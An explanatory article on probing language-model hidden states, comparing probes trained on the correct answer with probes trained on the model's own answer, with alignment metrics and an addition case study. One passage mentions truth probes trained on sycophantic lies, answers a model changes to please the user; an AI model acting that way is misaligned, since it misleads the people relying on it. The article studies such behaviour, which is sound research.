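# Comparing Probes for the Correct Answer with Probes for the Model's Own Answer

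## Two probes on one hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. Training the probe doesn't change the network. To learn whether a language model's internal activity carries the correct answer to a question, researchers train a probe to predict the correct answer. To learn where the model's own answer forms, they train a probe to predict that answer, right or wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have trained both probes on the same model and compared the results. The comparison is most interesting when the model is wrong. If a probe recovers the correct answer when the model is about to give a wrong one, the model may have found the answer but failed to report it. Whether that inference holds depends on what a probe can detect.

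### From a prompt to an answer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, breaks a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Attention lets the vector at the end of a question contain information from the whole question.

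Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the full equations. Leaving aside what happens inside each block, they come to

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

where hₗ is the vector at one token position after layer l, and Aₗ and Fₗ are what that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks added. This vector h is the hidden state. The running total from layer to layer has a name of its own, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. One consequence of all this adding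 matters for probes: whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything downstream has a use for it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. If "6" gets the highest probability and the model decodes greedily, meaning it always takes the top token, it answers six.

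### What a linear probe is

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear probe its name and its standard form:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is a hidden state, W has one row of weights for each possible label, b has one constant for each label, and p is the list of probabilities. For counts from one to nine, W has nine rows, each of which is a direction in hidden-state space. The probe scores "seven" by how far h lies along the row for seven, and its reading is the label with the highest score. An optimiser trains the probe on many labelled hidden states, adjusting W and b to lower the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right label. Training the probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places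 at once.

The formula closely resembles the model's own last step, with a few labels in place of the vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can view the unembedding as a probe whose classes are tokens. At the last layer, just before the answer, the model computes its answer from h with a linear map (apart from a normalisation step), so a linear probe for the model's answer should do well there almost by construction. Finding that answer several layers earlier is more informative.

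The experimenter has to choose which h to read. The small Gemma model that Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* has 26 layers, so a prompt of 30 tokens would produce 780 hidden states. The usual position is the one right before the answer. Sun and colleagues gave the model sums such as "327+471=" and read the equals sign. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, read the last token of the phrase that leads into the answer. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, no single position is the obvious choice, and Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, instead sampled 20 tokens from each written solution.

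Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer and keep the best one. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, chooses the layer using a development set, which is separate from the final test examples because choosing on those would inflate the result. With two probes, researchers must also decide whether both should use the same layer. Xiros and colleagues fix one layer for both. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), a study of counting in pictures, uses the best layer for each probe, so its two probes can come from different layers.

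Information is decodable when a probe recovers it on held-out examples. Even then, a high score needs a baseline for comparison, because a probe with enough freedom can succeed by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019 for properties of single words. They train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Park et al. and Xiros et al. train only linear probes, while Sun et al. and El-Shangiti et al. also try a small neural network as a probe.

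### One picture, two labels

Suppose we show a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) a picture of seven cups and ask how many there are. It answers six. This invented example follows the set-up of El-Shangiti and colleagues, who showed four such models pictures of one to nine objects and read h at the final text token.

The correct answer is y = 7 and the model's answer is ŷ = 6. We record both answers for every picture, along with the hidden state h. Training on the pairs (h, y) gives a ground-truth probe, and training on the pairs (h, ŷ) gives an output probe. When both probes read the same layer, the hidden states are identical and only the labels differ.

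The experimenter keeps the picture of the cups out of the training data, then gives its hidden state to the trained probes. If both probes work, the ground-truth probe should read seven and the output probe should read six. The experimenter marks six as correct for the output probe because its job is to predict the model's answer. Researchers look for this gap, where the hidden state contains the correct count but the model gives a different answer. If the ground-truth probe also reads six, the number seven may never have reached this hidden state in a form that a linear map can extract. El-Shangiti and colleagues would then suspect an earlier fault, in how the model processed the picture. One picture is weak evidence either way, so researchers rely on rates over many held-out examples.

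Many of those examples do not help distinguish the two probes, because y and ŷ are the same label whenever the model answers correctly. If the model were always right, the two training sets would be identical and would produce the same probe. The labels differ only when the model is wrong, so Sun and colleagues balanced their 800 sums between right and wrong answers.

Collecting ŷ can take care too. For a count or a multiple-choice letter, the experimenter runs the model and records its answer. Xiros and colleagues needed to know whether a model had treated a mathematics problem as solvable, though it might change course while reasoning. They had a second language model judge each solution and compared its judgments with human annotations on 100 samples.

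### Where the two probes come from

Alain and Bengio trained probes on the hidden layers of image classifiers to predict the correct image classes, so these were ground-truth probes, though they didn't use that term. Belinkov traces the idea of probing to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Work on translation systems and sentence vectors followed from 2016. The labels in this work were typically things like parts of speech, for which the model gives no answer of its own, so there was no second set of labels to compare.

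Researchers began probing for truth in 2022 and 2023. El-Shangiti and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Burns and colleagues (2023) for work on confidence and truth in a model's activations. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Marks and Tegmark then found that truth has a linear structure across model families and that the direction carries over between domains of fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes such a probe. The model reads a statement like "The city of Paris is in France", and a logistic regression, the two-label version of the formula above, uses the hidden state at the final token to classify it as true or false. The training subtracts the average hidden state and drops the constant b, which leaves a single direction through the origin. In *Inside-Out*, the probe receives a question and a candidate answer and classifies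 the answer as correct or incorrect.

Sun and colleagues put the two sets of labels side by side in July 2025, for addition. El-Shangiti and colleagues carried their design over to pictures. Park and colleagues built a version for multiple-choice questions, which Xiros and colleagues adapted to mathematics problems without a solution. The vocabulary changed along the way:

| Work | Ground-truth probe | Output probe |
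|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | probe for the ground-truth result | probe for the model's output |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | ground-truth count probe | output-count probe |
| Park and colleagues | knowledge probe | prediction probe |
| Xiros and colleagues | knowledge probe | verbalization probe |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) fits the table only in part. Its "truth probe" is a ground-truth probe, but the other probe is trained to predict the answer the task prescribes, which can differ from the answer the model gives.

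### Decodable, represented as correct, used

Calling a probe a "knowledge probe" is a stronger claim than calling it a "ground-truth probe", because it describes the model rather than the labels. Xiros and colleagues acknowledge that the correct label is a proxy for what the model knows. Three claims about the seven cups are easy to confuse here.

The weakest claim is that the correct answer is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover "seven" from h on pictures it was not trained on. A stronger claim is that the model represents seven as the correct answer, so that something in h marks seven as the number of cups, beyond any features of the picture that happen to correlate with seven. A separate claim is that the model uses this information when answering, which requires that the later layers read it and that it affects the number the model outputs.

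A probe succeeds whenever training finds a direction in h that varies with the label. Such a direction can exist simply because h still contains the facts that determine the answer, even if the model has not marked any answer as correct. Training also doesn't involve the layers after h, so the probe can rely on a direction that those layers don't use.

Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a probe could recover the right digit 98% of the time from a network that represented nothing as correct. In Jayabahu's main experiments, the prompt states the fact that the probe is meant to recover, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The paper therefore claims only that the fact can be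 decoded, not that the model believes or uses it.

Belinkov reports a test, run with Ravichander and Hovy, that bears on whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Every training example had the same value of some property, so the model had no reason to learn it. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the hidden states.

Keeping the probe linear helps somewhat, because a linear probe can only weigh the entries of h and add them, which leaves it little room to count cups itself. A correct reading therefore means that the count was already in h in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. The usual test for use is steering, which means changing h along a chosen direction during a run and checking whether the answer changes. El-Shangiti and colleagues call their probe results correlational and add a steering experiment for this reason. Even a successful steering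 experiment leaves some doubt, since changing h along a direction can change the answer without the model relying on that direction in an unmodified run.

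## How the alignment of two probes is measured

When a ground-truth probe and an output probe are both accurate on the same hidden states, those states carry both the correct count and the model's count. Accuracy doesn't show whether the two counts lie along one direction or quite separate ones, so researchers compare the probes directly. They can compare the probes' weights or their readings on the same examples. These methods can give such different results that an alignment score means little unless the reader knows which one produced it.

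### The angle between two directions

A probe for a yes-or-no label needs only one direction w, and it answers yes when wᵀh + b is above zero. For two such probes the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀw₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. When they are opposite, anything that moves one probe towards yes moves the other towards no. Dividing by the lengths is safe because multiplying a probe's w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any of its answers.

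With two probes for counts from one to nine, it is tempting to take the row for seven from each and compute their cosine, but the rows have a freedom that makes this unreliable. The softmax responds only to differences between scores. Adding the same vector v to all nine rows raises all nine scores by vᵀh and changes no probability. Training doesn't remove such a vector either. Under plain gradient descent the updates to the rows sum to zero, so the average row keeps whatever random value it started with. Park and colleagues subtract the average row before they compare anything:

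w̃ᵢ = wᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ wⱼ

With k labels, the centred rows span at most k − 1 dimensions because they sum to zero. The maximum is three for a question with four options and eight for counts from one to nine. The formula that El-Shangiti and colleagues give for their comparison does not include centring.

### Principal angles between two subspaces

With several directions per probe, the thing to compare is the probe subspace, the set of all directions that the centred rows can combine to make. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the first probe's subspace and make them the columns of a matrix Q₁. Do the same for the second probe to get Q₂. Now look for the direction in the first subspace and the direction in the second that lie closest together. The angle between them is the first principal angle, θ₁. Search again among the directions at right angles to those already chosen, and the closest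 pair gives θ₂, and so on until the dimensions run out. A single calculation replaces this search:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(Q₁ᵀQ₂)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own perpendicular axes.

As an example, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular unit vectors. The first probe spans e₁ and e₂. The second spans e₁ and f, where f is e₂ turned 60° towards e₃, so f = 0.5e₂ + 0.87e₃. The entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the dot products of each column of Q₁ with each column of Q₂, which are 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 0.5 in the second. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, and their arccosines, 0° and 60°, are the principal angles. Their mean, which Park and colleagues use as their summary, is 30°. The 0° angle shows that the planes share a direction, e₁. The mean alone does not show this, since two planes with angles of 30° and 30° have the same mean but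 no direction in common.

Suppose that training had instead given the second probe the directions (e₁ + f)/√2 and (e₁ − f)/√2. Each has a cosine of only 0.71 with e₁, but together they span the same plane as e₁ and f, so the singular values are again 1 and 0.5. El-Shangiti and colleagues compare subspaces because raw weights can differ when the subspace is the same.

Principal angles don't account for which direction goes with which label. Swapping a ground-truth probe's rows for six and seven leaves its subspace unchanged, so every principal angle between the original and the swapped probe is 0°. But the swapped probe predicts six wherever the original predicts seven, and vice versa. In the yes-or-no case, w and −w have a principal angle of 0° because they lie on the same line, although their cosine is −1. Small angles therefore show that two probes draw on the same part of the hidden state,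 but not that they give the same answer.

### SVCCA on weights, and a squared version

El-Shangiti and colleagues report a mean of cosines where Park and colleagues report a mean of angles. They call the score SVCCA, after singular vector canonical correlation analysis, a method that Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017 to compare the activations of different layers or networks. Applied to activations, it would have been useless here. Both probes read identical hidden states, so the similarity would be perfect whatever the labels. El-Shangiti and colleagues apply it to the probes' weight matrices instead. They take the k strongest singular directions of each matrix as the bases U₁ and U₂ (k now being a number the experimenter picks) and compute

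SVCCA = (1/k) Σᵢ σᵢ(U₁ᵀU₂)

For the two planes above, this is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The name can mislead because the original method uses correlations over examples, while this version uses cosines between directions and its calculation involves no examples. Also, the two probes' weights share exactly the same coordinate system only when both probes read the same layer, and the layers may differ when the best one is chosen for each probe.

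Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) use a third summary in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They trained probes to recover relations from a text, such as who is whose mother or which object is left of which, and then tested whether different kinds of relation occupy the same subspace. Their score is the mean of the squared cosines, which for the two planes is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The same pair of planes therefore scores 30°, 0.75 or 0.625, depending on the paper, so scores from different papers need to be converted before they are compared.

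The papers also differ in which directions they include. Park and colleagues keep every direction whose singular value exceeds rounding error, so a direction that barely changes the probe's scores counts as much as the strongest one. Keeping only the strongest few avoids this, but the result then depends on how many are kept.

### When weights and readings disagree

All the measures so far use only the probes' weights. Whether two probes give similar readings also depends on the hidden states, because their components along some directions vary together and their components along others hardly vary.

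Two probes can have orthogonal weight vectors and still give highly correlated readings. For example, two features of the hidden state might each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.9 across examples. One probe reads only the first feature, so w₁ = (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, so w₂ = (0, 1). The weight vectors have a cosine of 0 and an angle of 90° between them, but the probes' readings correlate at 0.9 because each reading is the value of one feature.

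Two probes can also point in nearly the same direction but give uncorrelated readings. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 100, and the probes are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The cosine is 0.98, so the directions are 11° apart. The first feature contributes 1 to the covariance of the readings and the second contributes 0.1 × (−0.1) × 100 = −1, so the covariance is zero and the readings are uncorrelated.

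Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a cosine that takes the data into account, the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. The numerator is the covariance of the two readings, and each square root is the standard deviation of one reading, so this covariance-weighted cosine is the correlation between the readings. It is 0.9 in the first example and 0 in the second.

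For subspaces, Park and colleagues use linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a similarity score that they take from Kornblith and colleagues (2019). Stack the hidden states of all examples as the rows of a matrix H and project them onto each probe's subspace, which gives X = HQ₁ and Y = HQ₂. After subtracting the column averages,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the projections spread the examples out in similar patterns. With one direction per probe it reduces to the squared correlation, so the features that correlate at 0.9 have a CKA of 0.81.

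| Measure | Two planes sharing one direction, the others 60° apart | Perpendicular directions, features correlating at 0.9 | Directions 11° apart, variances 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean principal angle | 30° | 90° | 11° |
| SVCCA on weights | 0.75 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.625 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.625 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | single directions only | 0.9 | 0 |

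The CKA for the planes assumes hidden states whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under that assumption, CKA equals the mean squared cosine, and the covariance-weighted cosine equals the plain one. Any disagreement between the two families of measures therefore comes from correlations or unequal variances in the hidden states. Park and colleagues give this explanation for finding nearly perpendicular subspaces together with a CKA well above chance. They point out that when variance in the residual stream is very uneven, two projections can stay correlated even if their subspaces barely overlap.

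One weakness of CKA is that a direction with large variance can dominate the score even if neither probe relies on it much. This happens because CKA projects onto the perpendicular basis Q, in which every direction of the subspace has unit length, however little weight the probe gives it. CKA therefore compares all the information in the two subspaces, including information the probes barely use.

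### Which cosine predicts performance

Similar probes should do well at each other's tasks, so one way to choose between the plain and the covariance-weighted cosine is to check which better predicts this transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements in one domain, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, and tested them in another. They measured transfer by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a linear fit on the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

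The plain cosine did poorly because it was near zero for most pairs of domains, so it didn't distinguish pairs with good transfer from pairs with poor transfer. For example, probes trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while probes trained on sycophantic lies (answers changed to please the user) reached only 0.60 on definitions. The hidden states had 8,192 entries but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, a probe's weights can be mostly noise, which the plain cosine counts in full.

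Ying and colleagues then checked the result on synthetic data, where they could set the angles. They generated labelled points in 500 to 1,000 dimensions from five distributions, some bell-shaped and some with heavy tails or skew. For each distribution, they trained one probe, built others at varying angles to it, and scored all of them on the same test set. Across all conditions, R² was at least 0.957 for the covariance-weighted cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the plain cosine.

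*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves why AUROC rises almost linearly with the covariance-weighted cosine. Let s be the gap between a probe's mean readings for true and for false statements, in units of the spread within each class. With equally many true and false statements and normally distributed readings, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The covariance-weighted cosine between the probe and the best linear probe for the task approaches s/√(4 + s²) when that best probe separates the classes well. These formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45 at s = 1, 0.92 and 0.71 at s = 2, and 0.98 and 0.83 at s = 3. The two S-shaped curves happen to have almost the same shape, so over this range the AUROC in excess of 0.5 stays between 0.56 and 0.60 times the cosine.

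The same proof shows that the relationship is no longer a straight line when the classes are unbalanced or hard to separate, when Σ measures only the spread within each class, or when the comparison probe is the difference between class averages.

These results compare truth probes from different domains, not a ground-truth probe with an output probe. The argument for the covariance-weighted cosine still applies, because this cosine equals the correlation between the readings of any two linear probes on any data.

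### What counts as a low or a high score

Two probe directions 80° apart in a hidden state with 4,096 entries are much closer than two random directions typically are, even though 80° seems almost unrelated in three dimensions. The squared cosines between a unit vector and 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to one, so they average 1/4,096. A typical cosine between random directions is therefore about 1/64, or 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1°. The cosine of 80° is 0.17, about eleven times as large.

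Random subspaces are slightly closer together than random directions. For two questions with four options each, Q₁ᵀQ₂ is a 3×3 matrix with entries of around 1/64. Its singular values average about 0.022, which corresponds to 88.7°. Park and colleagues got the same figure by drawing random weights, centring them and averaging over 100 pairs. Compared with this baseline, the mean angles of 60° to 80° they report for middle layers indicate a real overlap, though a small one at 80°.

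They also ran a random control for CKA, comparing each probe's projection with a projection onto a random subspace. The CKA was as high as about 0.2. It would have been below 0.001 if the hidden states had uncorrelated entries of equal variance, so nearly all of the 0.2 comes from a few high-variance directions that even a random projection picks up.

Random weights may give too low a baseline. A trained probe's weights are built from the hidden states in its training data. If those vary along only 100 directions, two probes trained on unrelated labels could have a typical cosine closer to 1/10 than to the 1/64 for random weights. Training both probes on shuffled labels would give a fairer baseline.

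A ceiling matters just as much. The natural assumption is that two probes reading the same information would have a cosine near 1, and with few training examples this is false. Suppose that two probes learn the same label from different samples. Each ends up with weights that consist of a shared signal plus its own noise, and the noise, spread over thousands of dimensions, is perpendicular to the signal and to the other probe's noise. If the noise is r times as long as the signal, the cosine between the probes is

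1 / (1 + r²)

Suppose two probes share the same signal, but each also contains its own noise, twice as long as the signal and orthogonal to both the signal and the other probe's noise. Their cosine similarity is then 0.2, an angle of 78°. Both probes might still work well if the hidden states hardly vary along the noise directions, but anyone who saw only the angle would wrongly conclude that they detect different things.

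To judge the cosine between a ground-truth probe and an output probe, first split the training data in half, train a probe of each kind on each half, and measure the cosine between the two probes of the same kind. If two ground-truth probes reach only 0.2, and two output probes do too, then a cosine of 0.15 between a ground-truth probe and an output probe is three quarters of the alignment that the data could have shown. Without this comparison, 0.15 would make the probes look nearly orthogonal.

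It is hard to judge how much this affects published results. Park and colleagues describe only random baselines for their angles, and El-Shangiti and colleagues state neither a random nor a same-label baseline for their SVCCA scores. The training sets are also not large. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Park and colleagues trained on 2,208 prompts, which include repeats of the same question with its options reordered. A probe with four options and a hidden state of 4,096 entries has over 16,000 weights. Angles near 90° between probes fitted this way could reflect separate directions, noisy weights, or both.

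### When most labels agree

The overlap between the two sets of labels distorts both accuracy and alignment. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that perfectly reads the model's answer, and nothing else, scores 90% against the correct answers. It looks like an excellent ground-truth probe but contains no information beyond the model's answer.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. In an example with 1,000 four-option questions, the model gets 900 right. One ground-truth probe recovers the correct answer on all 900 and on 10 of the 100 errors. Another recovers it on 850 of the 900 and on 60 of the errors. Both score 91% overall, but on the errors the first scores 10% and the second 60%. Guessing among the three options that the model did not choose would score 33%. Researchers therefore have to score the ground-truth probe on the model's errors. When there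 are only two possible labels, they also have to score it on the questions that the model got right, because a probe that reads the opposite of the model's answer would be right on every error and wrong on every other question.

Overlapping labels also raise alignment scores. If the truth y and the model's answer ŷ are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree on 90% of questions, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose a model represents them separately, with hidden state h = y e₁ + ŷ e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. Least-squares regression finds e₁ for the truth and e₂ for the output, so their cosine is correctly 0. A difference-of-means probe, one of the types that Ying and colleagues tried, subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. Because y and ŷ mostly agree, this difference includes both directions. The ground-truth probe points along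 e₁ + 0.8e₂ and the output probe along 0.8e₁ + e₂, so their cosine is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98. The first step of gradient descent on a logistic regression that starts from zero goes in the same difference-of-means direction, so a probe that stops training early keeps part of this inflated alignment.

The correlation between the truth and the model's answers also affects measures based on readings. That correlation is 0.8 here, so even the perfect pair, e₁ and e₂, has a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.8. A high score would reflect the model's accuracy more than where it represents its answers. Balancing the data helps. If the model is right on half the examples of each label, the correlation between y and ŷ is zero, and in this example both kinds of probe give a cosine of 0. If the model is right on every training example, no choice of measure can help, because y and ŷ are identical.

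### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

Researchers can also skip the output probe and compare the ground-truth probe's choices directly with the model's answers. The accuracy difference is the probe's accuracy minus the model's. A clearly positive difference on held-out questions means the probe extracts information that the model's answers lack.

A probe and a model can have an accuracy difference of zero and still give different answers to many questions. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both are right on 40, only the probe is right on 20, only the model is right on 20, and both are wrong on 20. Each has an accuracy of 60%, but they disagree on at least 40 questions. Park and colleagues therefore also measure the agreement rate, the share of questions on which the probe's most probable option is also the model's, and use one minus this rate as the size of the gap between knowing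 and answering. In the example, the gap is between 40% and 60%, depending on how often both choose the same wrong option.

Disagreement is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than that definition suggests. A badly trained probe also disagrees with the model, and a probe that picked at random among four options would agree with it only 25% of the time. The 20 questions that only the probe gets right support the idea that the model had the answer and failed to give it, but the 20 that only the model gets right add just as much to the gap and show only that the probe missed something.

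The agreement rate also ignores confidence. Park and colleagues measure that with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities over the options, p_M, with the probe's, p_K:

KL(p_M ‖ p_K) = Σᵢ p_M(i) ln( p_M(i) / p_K(i) )

The divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows when the probe gives little probability to options that the model favours. If the model puts 0.7 on the first of four options and 0.1 on each of the others, and the probe puts 0.4 on the first and 0.2 on each of the others, they agree on the answer and the divergence is 0.18. If the probe instead puts 0.7 on the second option and 0.1 on each of the others, the divergence is 1.17. One needs both measures because two nearly identical distributions can favour different answers. With two options, a model at 0.51 and 0.49 and a probe at 0.49 and 0.51 choose differently, but the divergence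 is below 0.001.

Park and colleagues note that divergences are comparable only between benchmarks with the same number of options. The divergence also depends on how the probe was trained. Doubling all of a probe's weights and constants makes it more confident without changing its choices, so the divergence changes but the accuracy difference and the agreement rate do not.

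## Three-digit addition

Addition suits a comparison of the two probes because the correct answer is always known, but collecting enough wrong answers is difficult. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 319,972 of the 320,400 pairs of three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. It got 3,329 wrong, or 1.04%.

The researchers gave the model two solved examples and instructed it to answer in the format x+y=z, without explanation. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so the token after the equals sign is the hundreds digit of its answer. The probes predict only that digit, which is enough to identify almost every wrong answer, because all but one of the 3,329 wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit. Both numbers are at least 100, so the digit ranges from 2 to 9 and a random guess is right one time in eight. The researchers drew their balanced set of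 right and wrong answers from the full run, with 100 sums for each hundreds digit in the model's answers. They trained the probes on 560 of these sums and tested them on the other 240.

### Reading a digit from an angle

Before training any probes, Sun and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the few directions in which they vary most. At layer 15 of 26 the digits were mixed together. At layer 25 they formed clusters, and the clusters lay roughly in a circle. This suggested a probe that reads an angle. The circular probe has two weight vectors and computes

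θ = atan2(w₁ᵀh, w₂ᵀh)

ŷ = 10θ / 2π

The two products w₁ᵀh and w₂ᵀh are the vertical and horizontal coordinates of a point on a plane. The function atan2 gives the angle of that point, from 0° to 360°. Each of the ten digits covers 36° of the circle.

If a hidden state gives −1.9 for the vertical coordinate and −0.6 for the horizontal one, the point lies to the lower left of the centre, at an angle of 252.5°. Dividing by 36 gives 7.01, so the probe's output is the digit 7. Doubling both coordinates would move the point farther from the centre without changing the angle or the digit. Training adjusts the directions and lengths of the two weight vectors until the probe's outputs are close to the labels. The scale jumps from 9.99 back to 0, so a hidden state just on the wrong side of the jump would produce a large training error. Here the jump falls in the empty part of the circle, since no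 sum starts with 0 or 1.

The researchers compared this probe with three others: a logistic regression, a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) with one hidden layer of 512 units, and a linear regression that predicts the digit as a single number, wᵀh + b, and rounds it. They call only the last of these the "linear probe", although the logistic regression would usually be called a linear probe too.

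The plain regression failed at every layer because it uses only one direction, and projecting a circle onto one direction gives some different digits the same value. With the digits spaced 36° apart, the vertical coordinate is 0.95 for both 2 and 3, −0.95 for both 7 and 8, and −0.59 for both 6 and 9. Changing the direction only changes which digits have equal or nearly equal values. The logistic regression avoids this by giving each digit its own direction, pointing from the centre of the circle towards that digit's cluster, and choosing the digit with the highest score.

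The circle is probably only part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues took the plain regression from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), which used it to read whole numbers, on a logarithmic scale, from Llama 2 and Mistral models. Those readings correlated strongly with the true values but came within 1% of them less than half the time. A regression's predictions can correlate well with a number and still round to the wrong digit, particularly with only 560 training examples.

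### Accuracy on the wrong answers

The other three probes improved with depth. Their accuracy on the model's own digit levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers, and their accuracy on the true digit, from the same hidden states, also passed 90%. The circular probe was about as accurate as the MLP, even though it has only two weight vectors. Sun and colleagues got similar results with subtraction mixed in, with numbers up to 99,999, and with Phi-3, a model from a different family.

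They do not report the ground-truth probe's accuracy separately for the sums that the model got wrong, which is the figure that matters most. The balanced data allow an estimate. If half the test sums are errors, the overall accuracy A is the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, so

A_wrong = 2A − A_right ≥ 2A − 1

Because about half of the 240 test sums are errors, an overall accuracy of 90% means at least 80% on the errors. A probe that copied the model's answer would score 0% on them and about 50% overall. The result therefore still supports the claim that the true digit is decodable from failed sums, although the 80% figure is imprecise. With only about 120 errors, it has a margin of error of roughly seven points, and if errors made up 40% of the test set instead of half, the minimum would drop to 75%.

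*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies models that pick the wrong one of several competing values from a prompt. It trains and scores a probe only on those failures. In one condition, the probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report much less favorable direct figures for addition in *The Shape of Addition*. They had models add three numbers of ten or twelve digits, and they read the hidden state before every digit of the answer. In one experiment, they trained an MLP to predict the true digit and replaced the model's digit with the MLP's prediction. This corrected 32% of the wrong digits from Qwen3-4B, 34% from Gemma 3 4B and 42% from Qwen3-8B.

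These sums are harder, which may explain part of the drop from 80%. The training data probably explain some of it too. Wen and colleagues don't describe balancing right and wrong answers for this probe, and the models got between 73% and 93% of digits right, so a probe could fit most of its labels by predicting the model's own answer. Sun and colleagues' balanced set prevented this. How often a probe recovers the correct answer when the model is wrong therefore depends partly on how many wrong answers were in its training data.

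### Does the probe do the sum itself?

A probe that outputs the correct total may have found it in the hidden state, or it may have found the two numbers there and added them. In the second case the success belongs to the probe, and the model need never have reached the right answer. Restricting the probe to a linear map is no protection here. If one direction u reads the first number and another direction v reads the second, then

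(u + v)ᵀh = uᵀh + vᵀh = a + b

and a single direction reads the sum. The ingredients are available, since Zhu and colleagues could read each input number at every later position in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested this objection by comparing layers. They trained MLP probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two input numbers, and accuracy was between 88% and 100% for each of the six digits. Probes for the true sum reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers. By this argument, if the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have predicted the sum accurately at layer 5, where the input digits could already be decoded.

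This evidence is decent but not conclusive. Reading six digits separately is easy for a probe. Adding them is harder, because the probe must combine the hundreds digits and work out whether the tens and units carry, and 560 examples may not be enough to learn that. The inputs may also be in a form that is easier to add by layer 20, so a probe could add them there even if the model hasn't finished the sum.

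*States Hidden in Hidden States* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, up to 39,000 questions of one type, and found a different pattern. In Qwen-72B, probes could identify the running total of a chain of additions within the first ten layers. At the final equals sign, probes on those layers chose the correct total from ten possibilities 75% of the time, compared with only 37% for probes on later layers. The early-layer probes were just as accurate when the model was prompted to ignore the formula and answer with the word "apple". Chen and colleagues conclude that early layers compute sums whatever the task. An equally good explanation is that the probes had enough examples to learn to add. Either way, the absence of a readable sum at layer 5 of Gemma seems specific to that model and that amount of training data, so it isn't conclusive on its own.

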